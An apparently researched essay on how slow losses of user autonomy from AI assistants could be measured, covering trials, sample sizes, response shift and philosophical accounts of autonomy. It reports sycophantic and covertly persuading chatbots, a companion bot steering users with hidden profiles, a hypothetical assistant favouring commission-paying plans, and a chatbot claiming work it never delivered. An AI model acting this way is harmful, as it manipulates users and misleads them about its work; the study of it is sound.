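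| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, three weeks | Preference for AI advice, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility, self-enhancement |

Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of chatbot type or conversation topic. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it. Loneliness could have led people to chat more, rather than chatting making them lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano also found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

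The reliance measure in Kirk and colleagues' trial is the closest of these outcomes to autonomy. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised reliance by 2.7 points compared with chatbots that avoided a relationship. Topic made a larger difference, with people who talked about their emotions and personal lives scoring 8.6 points higher than people who debated government policy. That gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

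Part of that gap may be due to the topic, since a conversation about a breakup produces more advice to act on than a debate about taxes. The measure also can't distinguish willing from unwilling reliance.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern resembles a loss of autonomy in SDT's sense, because someone who keeps returning to something she enjoys less and less may not endorse doing so. But the researchers measured wanting by how sad people were that the week's conversations were over. People can be sad to lose something they value and chose freely, so this measure is at best suggestive of lost autonomy.

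In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the outcome most relevant to autonomy is whom people would ask for personal advice. Participants still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap between people and AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.19, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice and slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (*d* = 0.20).

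These results don't show that participants were less autonomous, because they may have turned to the chatbot willingly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends asking not only whether people accepted advice, but also whether they understood its purpose, considered real alternatives, and could have declined or changed it. Asking these questions would make a trial like this one much more informative.

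Ibrahim and colleagues could also have easily added an autonomy scale. One group in their study didn't use the chatbots and answered only the first and last surveys. If everyone had rated the eight autonomy statements of the BPNSFS in both surveys, the researchers could have estimated whether three weeks of AI advice changed how free people felt in their lives.

Even then, the studies' designs would have interfered with what was being measured. Guingrich and Graziano required at least ten minutes of chatting or word games a day, Kirk and colleagues scheduled a conversation every weekday, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all 12 sessions. Fixed schedules make the groups comparable, but they also give people an outside reason to talk to the chatbot. A participant who feels obliged to log on may feel that way because of the payment. Researchers who decide how often participants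 use AI also can't easily observe them drifting into using it more than they would like.

Two studies from late 2026 cover longer periods but focus on other outcomes. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up on a five-week experiment from 2024 in which some participants used AI for social and emotional purposes. Those participants became more attached to it, but their self-reported dependency didn't measurably increase. The researchers therefore surveyed the experiment's participants again about a year later, asking about dependence, problematic use, loneliness and social connectedness.

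*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots by the second. The researchers kept them in the main analysis and counted their use as zero. A study that tracks autonomy over time should also keep people who quit, since they can still answer the general BPNSFS.

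## Could repeated questionnaires detect a slow loss of autonomy?

None of the year-long studies described so far measured chatbot users' autonomy. Researchers could do so by giving the same people the same questionnaire several times. With a few thousand participants, they could detect a small average loss, but they could seldom show that a particular person had lost autonomy. They would also have to check that a year of using an assistant hadn't changed how people understand the questions.

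### One person's change

Suppose Ruth answers the four BPNSFS statements about autonomy satisfaction in January and again in December. Among the students Wei and colleagues surveyed, the typical error in one person's score, or *standard error of measurement*, was about 0.37 points, assuming alpha fairly estimates the score's reliability.

Both of Ruth's scores contain error, so the typical error in the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 0.52 points. If her autonomy hasn't changed, the two scores will differ by less than 1.96 times that amount about 95% of the time:

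1.96 × √2 × 0.37 ≈ 1.03 points

Psychologists call a change larger than this *reliable*, meaning that random error alone would rarely produce it. Ruth's score is the average of four whole-number answers, so it moves in steps of 0.25 and would have to change by at least 1.25 points to count as reliable. If she lowered all four answers by a point, a large change on a five-point scale, the 1-point drop in her score would still be slightly too small.

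The threshold may be too low, because alpha only reflects how consistently people answer different statements on one occasion. Alpha doesn't capture the effect of a bad week at work, which would lower all four answers together. When Kuźma and colleagues gave the scale to students twice, a month apart, the lowest correlation for any subscale was 0.63. Using that as the reliability raises the threshold to about 1.37 points. But this also treats any real change during the month as error, so the true threshold is probably between the two values.

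A longer questionnaire would help. Detecting a half-point change in one person would require a reliability of about 0.95. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, the scale would need about 20 statements as good as the present four to reach that level. Even then, an evaluator who looked for reliable losses among 10,000 users would flag up to 250 people whose autonomy hadn't changed.

### How many people a trial needs

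Random errors largely cancel out in averages, so a trial can detect a much smaller change in a group's average than in Ruth's score. Suppose evaluators randomly assign people to one of two assistants and compare the groups' average autonomy satisfaction a year later. They want to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is 0.08 points among Wei and colleagues' students. The worse assistant would produce that difference if it led one user in three to lower one of the four answers by a point. It would also do so if 8% of users' scores fell by a full point and nobody else's changed, which would be more worrying even though the average is the same.

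A standard formula gives the number of people who must finish the trial in each group:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For *d* = 0.1, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group.

Evaluators can reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for the January scores, because much of the variation in December comes from some people having felt freer than others all along. If the two sets of scores correlate at *r*, the adjustment removes a share *r*² of the variation, and the trial needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, that is about 800 per group.

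Many participants won't finish the trial. In *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, 37.1% of participants answered the second survey. With the same retention, a trial that needs 800 people per group at the end would have to recruit about 2,160 per group (800 / 0.371).

| Difference to detect | In points on the scale | Finishers per group | Finishers per group, using January scores | Recruits per group at 37.1% retention |
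|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 0.16 | 390 | 200 | 540 |
| 0.1 SD | 0.08 | 1,570 | 800 | 2,160 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.04 | 6,280 | 3,200 | 8,630 |

*The last column assumes that evaluators use the January scores and that these correlate at 0.7 with the December scores.*

That correlation is probably too high for a year, since Kuźma and colleagues found values between 0.63 and 0.79 after only a month. If it were 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require recruiting about 3,170 people per group so that about 1,180 finished.

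These numbers are large but feasible. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months, and Heiskari's six-country survey began with 8,806 people. Neither project assigned people to a technology at random, which would have cost more. A company with millions of users could recruit 4,000 of them far more easily than a university could.

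### Who drops out

Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost numbers, but it doesn't make the people who remain representative. In *Living with AI Companions*, 1,182 people answered the first survey. Almost 60% of them had left Prolific, the platform that recruited them, before the second, so the researchers could no longer contact them. Of the roughly 480 who remained, 439 answered again, so most of the loss came from people leaving the platform rather than refusing to answer. A company that can contact its own users might get many more of them to answer again.

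The second sample also overrepresented lighter chatbot users, people with lower well-being and experienced survey-takers. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in the intensity of chatbot use, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being. People who had completed many earlier tasks on Prolific were much more likely to return.

Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. The first average covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, so some of the fall probably reflects differences between those who returned and those who didn't, rather than any effect of a year with AI companions. An evaluator should compare the first and second scores of the same people.

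The researchers used a Heckman correction to deal with dropout. They used answers to the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return, then included a term based on that estimate in their models of later outcomes. As they acknowledge, this can't remove bias from things they didn't measure. If two users gave identical answers in the first survey, and one later lost autonomy and stopped responding because of it, the researchers couldn't tell them apart using the first survey's data.

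If harmed users are less likely to return for the second survey, the results will understate the loss of autonomy. Suppose an assistant lowers autonomy by one point for 10% of its users and doesn't affect the rest, so the true average loss is 0.1 points. If 20% of the harmed users and 39% of the others return, overall retention is again 37.1%, but harmed users make up only 5.4% of the sample and the average loss appears to be 0.054 points. By the formula above, a trial would need about 3.4 times as many people to detect this apparent loss as to detect the real one. If harmed users were more likely to return, perhaps because they had become attached to the product, the survey would exaggerate the loss.

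Surveying people more than twice lets researchers partly check whether those whose answers change are more likely to drop out. In *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) surveyed literature students at three Chinese universities four times within a year, and 77% stayed to the end. The researchers found no sign that students whose answers changed between the first two surveys were more likely to leave later. This check can't detect changes that happened after a student's last survey.

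### How large a slow effect might be

The choice of 0.1 standard deviations was arbitrary, and the true effect of an assistant could be smaller. Research on persuasion offers one guide to its size. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

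Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the open conversation could have greatly overestimated the effect of covert argument by assuming that weeks of it would shift attitudes at least as much.

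Effects on autonomy may differ from effects on a political attitude, because an economic policy probably came up in few of the participants' conversations, whereas Ruth's assistant affects her decisions many times a day. Still, the experiment is a reason to expect slow effects to be small over a couple of months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations on autonomy, a trial would need about 6,900 people per group to finish, even after using the January scores. If it retained the same share of participants as the Character.AI study, it would have to recruit about 18,700 per group.

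A longer trial would need far fewer people if the effect kept growing. At the same weekly rate, an effect of 0.034 after eight weeks would grow to 0.22 after a year, and about 160 people per group would need to finish the trial. But effects often level off, as the gap in felt autonomy did after the fifth round of Faas and colleagues' drone experiment. Evaluators therefore need to survey people several times during the year, because scores from only January and December can't show whether a loss is still getting worse.

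### Whether the question still means the same thing

These calculations assume that a given answer reflects the same amount of autonomy in December as in January. Researchers call this *longitudinal measurement invariance*, and they usually test it with a model of how people answer each statement:

answer = intercept + loading × autonomy + error

The loading is how much the answer to a statement rises when autonomy rises by one point, and the intercept is the expected answer when autonomy is zero. The tests come in three stages, each stricter than the last. *Configural* invariance requires the same statements to group together on both occasions. *Metric* invariance also requires the loadings to stay the same, and *scalar* invariance requires both the loadings and the intercepts to stay the same. To detect a loss, researchers have to compare averages from the two occasions, which requires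 scalar invariance, just as comparing averages between countries does.

Very small changes in how people use the rating scale can make such a comparison unreliable. If people rated one of the four statements a third of a point higher without any change in their autonomy, the average score would rise by 0.08 points, enough to hide a loss of 0.1 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues' validation of the BPNSFS did not test for such changes over time, because it compared countries rather than the same people a year apart.

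Du and Yu tested the first two stages for their scales of AI reliance and writing confidence, and both passed. They didn't report a scalar test. Metric invariance is enough for their main question, how changes in reliance and confidence predict each other, but not for interpreting the average scores, which hardly changed all year. The students' confidence may have stayed level, or it may have fallen while they began to judge it by a lower standard. Du and Yu also averaged the statements into two bundles per scale before testing, which makes a change in a single statement harder to see.

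### How an assistant could change the answers

Health researchers have studied a similar problem in patients, who sometimes report a good quality of life even as their illness gets worse. They call it *response shift* and distinguish three forms.

*Recalibration* is a change in the standard people use to rate themselves. In January, Ruth gives herself a 4 for choice and freedom because she picks her own insurance, plans her own week and decides how to answer her manager. By December, the assistant does most of this. Choosing between its two suggestions now feels like plenty of freedom to her, so she gives herself a 4 again.

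*Reprioritisation* is a change in how much different parts of life matter to someone. In January, Ruth thinks mainly about her money when she rates how free she feels. By December, money no longer seems important to her, and she thinks about her evenings, which she can spend as she likes. Her score rises because her values have changed, even if she now has less say over her money.

*Reconceptualisation* is a change in what the words mean to her. In January, "my decisions" meant choices she had worked out herself. After a year of approving what the assistant proposes, she also counts those approvals as her decisions. She can then honestly agree that her decisions reflect what she really wants, although the statement no longer means what it did in January.

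The invariance tests can detect some of these shifts. Recalibration tends to change the intercepts, reprioritisation tends to change the loadings, and reconceptualisation tends to change how the statements group together. But if Ruth and others like her become more generous by the same amount on all four statements, the scale will pass every test and their answers will look exactly as they would if their autonomy had risen.

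If users' standards shift over the year for a reason that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, random assignment cancels the shift out of the comparison. It doesn't cancel out a shift caused by one of the assistants. A user's standards may well depend on how much the assistant does for her, so evaluators should test measurement invariance between the groups as well as between the surveys.

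They can also look for recalibration directly by asking Ruth in December to rate January again by her present standards. If she gave herself 3.5 in January and 4 in December, but now rates January at 4.5, the apparent gain becomes a loss. Her memory may be poor, though, and people who believe a product has helped them may remember the past as worse than it was. Alternatively, they can have her rate an invented person in both months, such as a man who always opens whichever savings account his assistant lists first. If she gives him a 2 for freedom in January and a 3 in December, her standard has probably changed. This method doesn't rely on memory, but it assumes she judges herself and the invented man by the same standard.

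### People who differ and people who change

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of AI report less autonomy than light users. The heavy users may always have felt less free, for instance because they have demanding jobs, which also lead them to use AI more. To find out whether AI use gradually reduces autonomy, researchers need to know whether the same person reports less autonomy after using AI more than she usually does.

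Stable differences between people can be large. In *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy*, which surveyed students three times, they accounted for between 38% and 47% of the variation in scores. The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* separates them out. If Ruth answers a survey in March, the model divides her score into three parts:

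score in March = everyone's average in March + Ruth's usual distance from the average + her deviation in March

Ruth's usual distance from the average is her "random intercept". The model sets this aside and analyzes how far people deviate from their own usual levels at each survey. It estimates whether people who use AI more than usual at one survey report less autonomy than usual at the next, after allowing for how autonomous they already felt. It also estimates whether feeling less autonomous than usual predicts more AI use later.

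In Du and Yu's study, when students' confidence in their creative writing fell below their own usual level, they relied more on AI at the next survey (β = −0.276). The path from higher reliance to lower confidence was much weaker (β = −0.085, *p* = 0.07). Confidence in writing is closer to competence than to autonomy, but the same could happen with autonomy scores. If people turn to an assistant *because* they feel powerless, a simple survey will make the assistant look like the cause of that feeling.

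Du and Yu do not treat the weaker result as evidence that reliance does no harm. In their simulations, a study with 387 students had only a 53% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and an 80% chance would require about 700 students. The 53% adds little to the *p*-value, because it assumes the estimated effect is exactly right, and an estimate close to the threshold for significance will always give a figure near 50%. The figure of 700 is more useful, as a minimum for anyone planning a similar study of autonomy.

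If every user's autonomy declined steadily, the decline would show up in the average score across users at each survey, which the model also sets aside. The cross-lagged paths describe what follows a temporary rise or fall. To find a gradual loss, researchers would do better with a *growth model*, which fits a line to each person's scores and tests whether the lines slope downwards more steeply for users of one assistant than for users of another. It needs at least three surveys, and more if the loss might speed up or level off.

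The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries over 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question, but showed no significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. The single question may have detected a change that the broader measure obscured, or the result may be due to chance. Folk and Dunn warn that their analyses were exploratory. Evaluators of autonomy should choose their main measure before they see any scores.

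### Asking more often

When Ruth answers a questionnaire in December, she has to summarise weeks or months from memory. *Experience sampling* avoids this by asking people about the present. Ruth's phone might prompt her at five random moments a day for two weeks, asking what she is doing, whether the assistant is involved, and how much she is doing it because she wants to. An evaluator could then compare her answers when she is using the assistant with her answers when she isn't, which an annual survey doesn't allow.

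Asking more often also makes one person's score more precise. Suppose Ruth's daily ratings vary around her usual level with a standard deviation of 0.6. The average of 14 days has a typical error of 0.6 / √14, or 0.16 points. An evaluator who compared two weeks in January with two weeks in December could detect a change of about 0.44 points in Ruth alone, instead of 1.03. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, because good and bad days tend to come in runs. Averaging doesn't help with response shift, because a change in Ruth's standard would affect all her December answers.

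People will answer daily questions for a short time. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, Li, Yang and Bao (2026) asked 260 Chinese design students about their AI use and their confidence on 14 teaching days and received 98% of the possible reports. Students who used AI more than usual on one day were slightly more confident the next (β = 0.043), and those who were more confident than usual used AI slightly more the next day (β = 0.059).

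This seems to conflict with Du and Yu's results, in which lower confidence came before greater reliance. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues asked about the use of AI, while Du and Yu asked how much students relied on it for work they would otherwise have done themselves. The surveys were also a day apart in one study and at least nine weeks apart in the other. An assistant could make Ruth more confident the next morning by helping her finish a task, but still leave her less confident after a year in which she finished nothing alone. A two-week diary would show only the first effect. Researchers could repeat the diary every few months to look for both.

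### What repeated questions do to people

Asking people about autonomy repeatedly may change their answers. If Ruth has to consider every month whether her decisions reflect what she really wants, she may start thinking about it when the assistant makes a suggestion. The survey would then help protect her autonomy, and the trial would underestimate the harm to ordinary users, who don't take the survey. She may also repeat her earlier answers to seem consistent, or get bored and tick the same box for every statement. Du and Yu removed three students from their first survey for answering almost every statement identically.

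Recording people's conversations can have a similar effect. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants who know researchers are logging their chats may use a chatbot differently from people who use it for their own purposes. Ruth might not ask whether to leave her partner if she thought a researcher would read the question.

Comparing two groups that answer the same surveys removes any effect the surveys have equally on both. It doesn't remove an effect that differs between the groups, such as if the questions make Ruth wary of a pushy assistant but would have made no difference with a restrained one. Evaluators can measure this by randomly assigning some participants in each group to answer only in January and December. If their December scores differ from those of people who also answered every month, the monthly surveys have affected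 the result. This requires a larger trial because the groups being compared are smaller.

### Finding people who don't use AI

To learn whether AI assistants in general reduce autonomy, researchers would ideally compare users with similar people who don't use them, but such people are increasingly hard to find. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) cites estimates that over a billion people use language models and other generative AI. Those who still avoid AI may do so because they value making their own decisions, which would make them a misleading comparison for Ruth.

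Particular uses of AI are less common than AI use in general. Hedrih reports that in Folk and Dunn's study, only 26% to 30% of participants at each survey used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions. Researchers could therefore still find many people who don't ask AI about their marriages, but they couldn't treat these people as unexposed to AI, since most of them might use it for work emails.

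Researchers could also pay a randomly chosen group to stop using AI for some months, but some of them would start again. If 40% did, and the true effect was 0.1 standard deviations, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.06, and about 2,220 people per group would have to complete the trial instead of 800. The trial would also measure the effect of giving up AI, which isn't simply the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who has forgotten how to plan a budget may feel less free without the assistant, so a harmful dependence could look like a benefit. Researchers could make a better comparison if an employer introduced an assistant to its teams in a random order, but only until the last team got it.

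Most trials avoid the problem by comparing one chatbot with another. Fang and colleagues compared versions of a single chatbot, and everyone in Velez and colleagues' experiment used a chatbot. A developer can use this design to check whether a new model is worse for autonomy than the old one, but it can't detect a loss that both models cause equally.

A trial that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a loss that builds up over many releases. Suppose a developer releases five models, and each lowers users' autonomy by 0.05 standard deviations compared with the one before. A trial that 800 people per group finish would have only about a 30% chance of detecting each step, so most of the models would probably pass. By the fifth release, autonomy would be 0.25 standard deviations lower than under the original model. The developer could detect that loss with fewer than 200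 people per group finishing the trial, but only by keeping the original model running and comparing each new one with it.

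## Can people feel autonomous while losing autonomy?

Even the largest of these trials could only detect a loss of autonomy that affects how people feel about their choices. Suppose that in January Ruth wanted to leave her office job and train as a nurse. Whenever she brought it up, her AI assistant asked about her debts, praised her for saving sensibly and went back to her budget. It never advised her against nursing. By December she no longer wants to be a nurse and is glad she changed her mind. She would strongly agree that her decisions reflect what she really wants, and it hasn't occurred to her that the assistant influenced this one.

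If cases like this are common, an autonomy score could hold steady or even rise while people lose autonomy. But that depends on whether assistants can change people this quietly, and few studies bear on that question. It also depends on whether someone who sincerely endorses her choice, as Ruth does, has lost any autonomy, which philosophers have debated for decades.

### Is the wish still hers?

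Harry Frankfurt's answer is that autonomy depends on people's desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette but wish the craving didn't move him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt counts an action as free when the person wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire behind it. On this view Ruth is autonomous, because she wants to stay in her job and is happy that she does.

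Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that he dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires and required only that they be able to ask whether they do. Ruth's contentment doesn't show that she can still ask this. If she has fallen out of the habit of asking herself such questions because the assistant always has an answer ready, she may be less autonomous on Dworkin's view even though she likes every answer.

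People taking the BPNSFS report whether their decisions reflect what they really want, which is close to a direct test of endorsement. Someone who accepts Frankfurt's view has little reason to distrust Ruth's high score. The usual objection to his view is that manipulation can affect people's opinions of their desires as easily as the desires themselves. The conversations that put Ruth off nursing may also have made her glad of the change. Asking whether she approves of being glad doesn't help, because the conversations could have produced that approval too.

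In Marilyn Friedman's best-known example, a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't feel so disobedient. Most people would say that her reluctance is more truly her own than her disapproval of it. Similarly, if Ruth still catches herself reading about nursing courses and feels silly afterwards, the impulse may be more her own than the embarrassment. A questionnaire about her considered opinion would mostly record the embarrassment.

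John Christman and Alfred Mele look instead at how a person came to have a desire. In Christman's version, roughly, Ruth is autonomous if she wouldn't have resisted the change had she paid attention to how it was happening. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, adds that endorsement doesn't count if it formed under conditions that effectively prevented reflection. To apply this test, someone would have to show Ruth the year's conversations and see whether she accepts what happened or feels cheated. Asking her how free she feels now can't replace this. The test is still imperfect, because the assistant may also have influenced her reaction.

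### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's work on *adaptive preferences* concerns people who stop wanting what they think they can't have. His example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the assistant had convinced Ruth that she couldn't afford to retrain, she might soon have come to believe that she had never liked hospitals.

Elster contrasts this with deliberate *character planning*. Ruth could look at her debts, conclude that nursing is out of reach for now and try to find things to enjoy in her present job. She would end up in the same office, equally content and with the same autonomy score, but this time she would have chosen to adapt instead of having it happen to her.

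Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that the difference lies in covert influence, where the person is *necessarily* unaware of what explains their preference. The fox can't think "I call these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still sincerely believe they are sour, whereas Ruth can know exactly why she is making the best of her job and keep doing it.

Colburn also points out that people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the desire for food or sleep, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous. An evaluator therefore can't count every unnoticed influence as an erosion of autonomy. If Ruth has come to like short emails because her assistant writes short ones, she could learn this and still like them.

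### Being free to refuse

Marina Oshana, Natalie Stoljar and Paul Benson have argued that autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances, a view often called relational. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people must be free of outside constraint when they form their desires and plans, and someone who voluntarily enters a situation where others severely limit her choices is no longer autonomous in it. On this view, if Ruth had gladly agreed to consider only the careers her assistant approved, her gladness wouldn't make her autonomous.

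Critics object that this view makes autonomy available only to people whose way of life the theorist approves of. Someone who freely joins a strict religious order would fail the test. SDT's founders would resist the view for similar reasons, because they count willing dependence as compatible with autonomy. But the view gives an evaluator something to check besides Ruth's feelings, such as whether she can overrule the assistant, switch it off or easily get advice elsewhere.

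Benson has also argued that autonomous people need enough self-worth to trust their ability to make decisions. By that standard, Ruth could lose autonomy just by coming to believe that the assistant's judgement is always better than hers. She could report this belief if asked, but the BPNSFS's autonomy statements don't cover it.

### How SDT's founders could reply

SDT's founders could answer that people usually feel it when they lose autonomy. Ryan and colleagues write that people who act autonomously can draw on their vitality, or energy, to regulate what they do. They add that people are sensitive to variations in autonomy and behave differently when they feel controlled. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) reviews research on the benefits of acting autonomously rather than being controlled. If the assistant had really overridden Ruth's wishes, she should have less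 energy and enthusiasm than before, and an evaluator could measure both.

This reply is more convincing because guilt and shame also count as pressure in SDT. If Ruth had cared deeply about nursing and merely absorbed the assistant's caution, she would probably feel some unease, perhaps a nagging sense that she *ought* to be sensible, which would lower her score.

The reply is much weaker when an influence doesn't feel like pressure. The evidence about vitality and behaviour mostly comes from comparing people who feel controlled with people who don't, so it can't show that influence has the same effects when people don't feel controlled. Ruth may also have no conflict to feel. Suppose three savings plans would suit her equally well, and the assistant always recommends the one that pays its developer a commission. The plan fits her values, so she has no reason to feel uneasy or drained, even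 though the developer's interests determined which one she got.

SDT researchers could agree that hidden commissions undermine Ruth's autonomy, since Calvo and colleagues' definition of autonomy in technology rules out deception. But they would then have to accept that her questionnaire answers can't reveal the problem.

### Daily users who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* shows how empowered people can feel when they use AI. Between April and June 2025, Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy Gemic collected data from 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed each participant for about two hours at home or at work. The researchers defined agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, which covers competence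 as well as autonomy.

The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency. Participants felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions. One American participant, whom the researchers call Angela, had several jobs and felt estranged from her friends and family. She credited a chatbot with helping her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If she is right, she actually has more control over her life, and a questionnaire showing a rise in her autonomy would be correct.

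But participants' sense of agency didn't depend much on how well the AI worked. A chatbot told Rhonda, a business owner, that it was preparing her presentation for investors, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using AI, which she also credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student received investment advice based on an invented figure, discovered this only after a long exchange, and laughed it off. People can reasonably tolerate errors from a tool that helps them overall, but their continued enthusiasm is weak evidence of the quality of its advice. Users even tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations higher.

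The people who reported the largest gains had the least stable lives. They also set the fewest limits on their use of AI and were more likely to consult it about sensitive matters. In a survey, their answers could raise the average autonomy score even though bad advice would probably hurt them most.

The researchers warn that some of the gains may be illusory. AI may have made people more confident without improving their skills or circumstances, or it may help them now while weakening their ability to act later. The study didn't test what participants could do without AI, so it can't show how often this happens. The sample was also small and made up of keen users. Google, which sells one of the chatbots, paid for the research.

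Some participants did suspect they were losing something. Travis was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, but he had noticed himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed it wrote far better than she could, and then blamed herself for wasting time. She was already less than fully autonomous by Benson's standard of trusting one's own judgement. But she said she had doubted herself long before she used AI, so the chatbot may only have made an old problem worse.

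### What users of "Day" hadn't noticed

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) came closer to testing whether people notice a chatbot steering them. They built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults talked to it for about a month, averaging nine sessions each. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it was following a strategy. In one mode, Day kept pursuing a subject in depth. In the other, it got "bored" and changed the subject. Eighteen participants experienced both modes. Before each session, a second AI model reviewed the participant's earlier chats and gave Day a psychological profile of the participant and goals for the conversation.

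The researchers then revealed all this in stages during a 40-minute interview:

1. Participants read through their own chat history and picked out moments that seemed notable.
2. They read excerpts from other people's chats with Day, and some began to see patterns in its behaviour.
3. They saw Day's profile of them, its stored memories, its advice on how to talk to them and its goals.

Half of the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. One felt "pushed" and said she needed time to relax. These participants noticed part of the steering because it felt like pressure, as SDT predicts.

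Seeing the strategy still changed how all 22 participants understood Day's part in the conversations. One hadn't known that Day was pursuing goals. The woman who had felt pushed now thought of Day as the "mastermind" of their conversations. Half reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day avoided deep subjects because it had learned that they didn't want to discuss them, but in that mode Day never went deep with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence Day, because they had overestimated how much control they had.

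Some participants didn't mind. One woman compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. One man said he would rather not know, because he would keep looking for the hooks. After the reveal, more than half of the participants wanted some control over Day's behaviour, such as being able to tell it not to dig so deep when they were tired.

Yun and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency and didn't measure autonomy, so nobody knows whether the reveal would have lowered anyone's autonomy score. Day also steered conversations rather than decisions about money or marriage, although 12 participants acted on its suggestions, such as meditating or visiting a bookshop. The reveal itself may have made harmless features look sinister. Most people would probably be startled to read a psychological profile of themselves, even one that had only made the chatbot more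 pleasant to talk to.

The method would still be useful to an evaluator because it puts Christman's test into practice. Researchers could ask people to rate their autonomy, show them how the system had been guiding them, and then ask them to rate the same period again. If the ratings fell sharply, the first ratings had depended on people not knowing about the guidance. The shock of seeing one's own profile could also lower the ratings, so the researchers could show a comparison group equally detailed records from a chatbot that had no goals of its own.

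### Students who did notice

People can sometimes feel that they are losing autonomy, and the software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* who called their AI-reliant work hollow are good evidence of this. The study followed 43 students through a term-long team project in which the course encouraged them to use AI. In focus groups afterwards, some said they were ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge. Others took no pride in the project or said it didn't feel like their work. Students who felt this way would have had trouble agreeing that their choices on the project expressed who they were, so the BPNSFS's autonomy statements might well have captured the feeling.

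The students' own survey answers gave little sign of it. Nearly all agreed that AI had saved time or helped their team reach its goals. The closest thing to a warning was that 15 of 37 respondents after the first phase, and 14 of 38 after the second, disagreed that AI had helped them learn about software architecture. Because these questions were about usefulness, the study doesn't show that an autonomy scale would have failed, but it does show that a company could easily miss the problem by asking users only whether its product helps.

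Even these students seem to have overlooked some of what they had handed over to AI. In the focus groups, they repeatedly denied that AI had made their architectural decisions. Yet one student had written in a survey that they used AI to find out which files the backend (the part of the system that users don't see) needed and what to put in them, which largely determines the architecture. The researchers suspect that students gave up such decisions without realising how important they were. But the quoted examples come from different people, so they don't prove that any student was wrong about their own work.

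The students also had an advantage that Ruth lacks, because bad code eventually stops working. One team accepted whatever the AI produced until its project failed just before the first deadline. The team members then spent three hours watching tutorials on the software framework they were using, and only then knew enough to conclude that the AI was bad at it. When Ruth takes advice about her partner, no such failure alerts her to a problem, and she never finds out how the conversation would have gone if she had trusted her own judgement.

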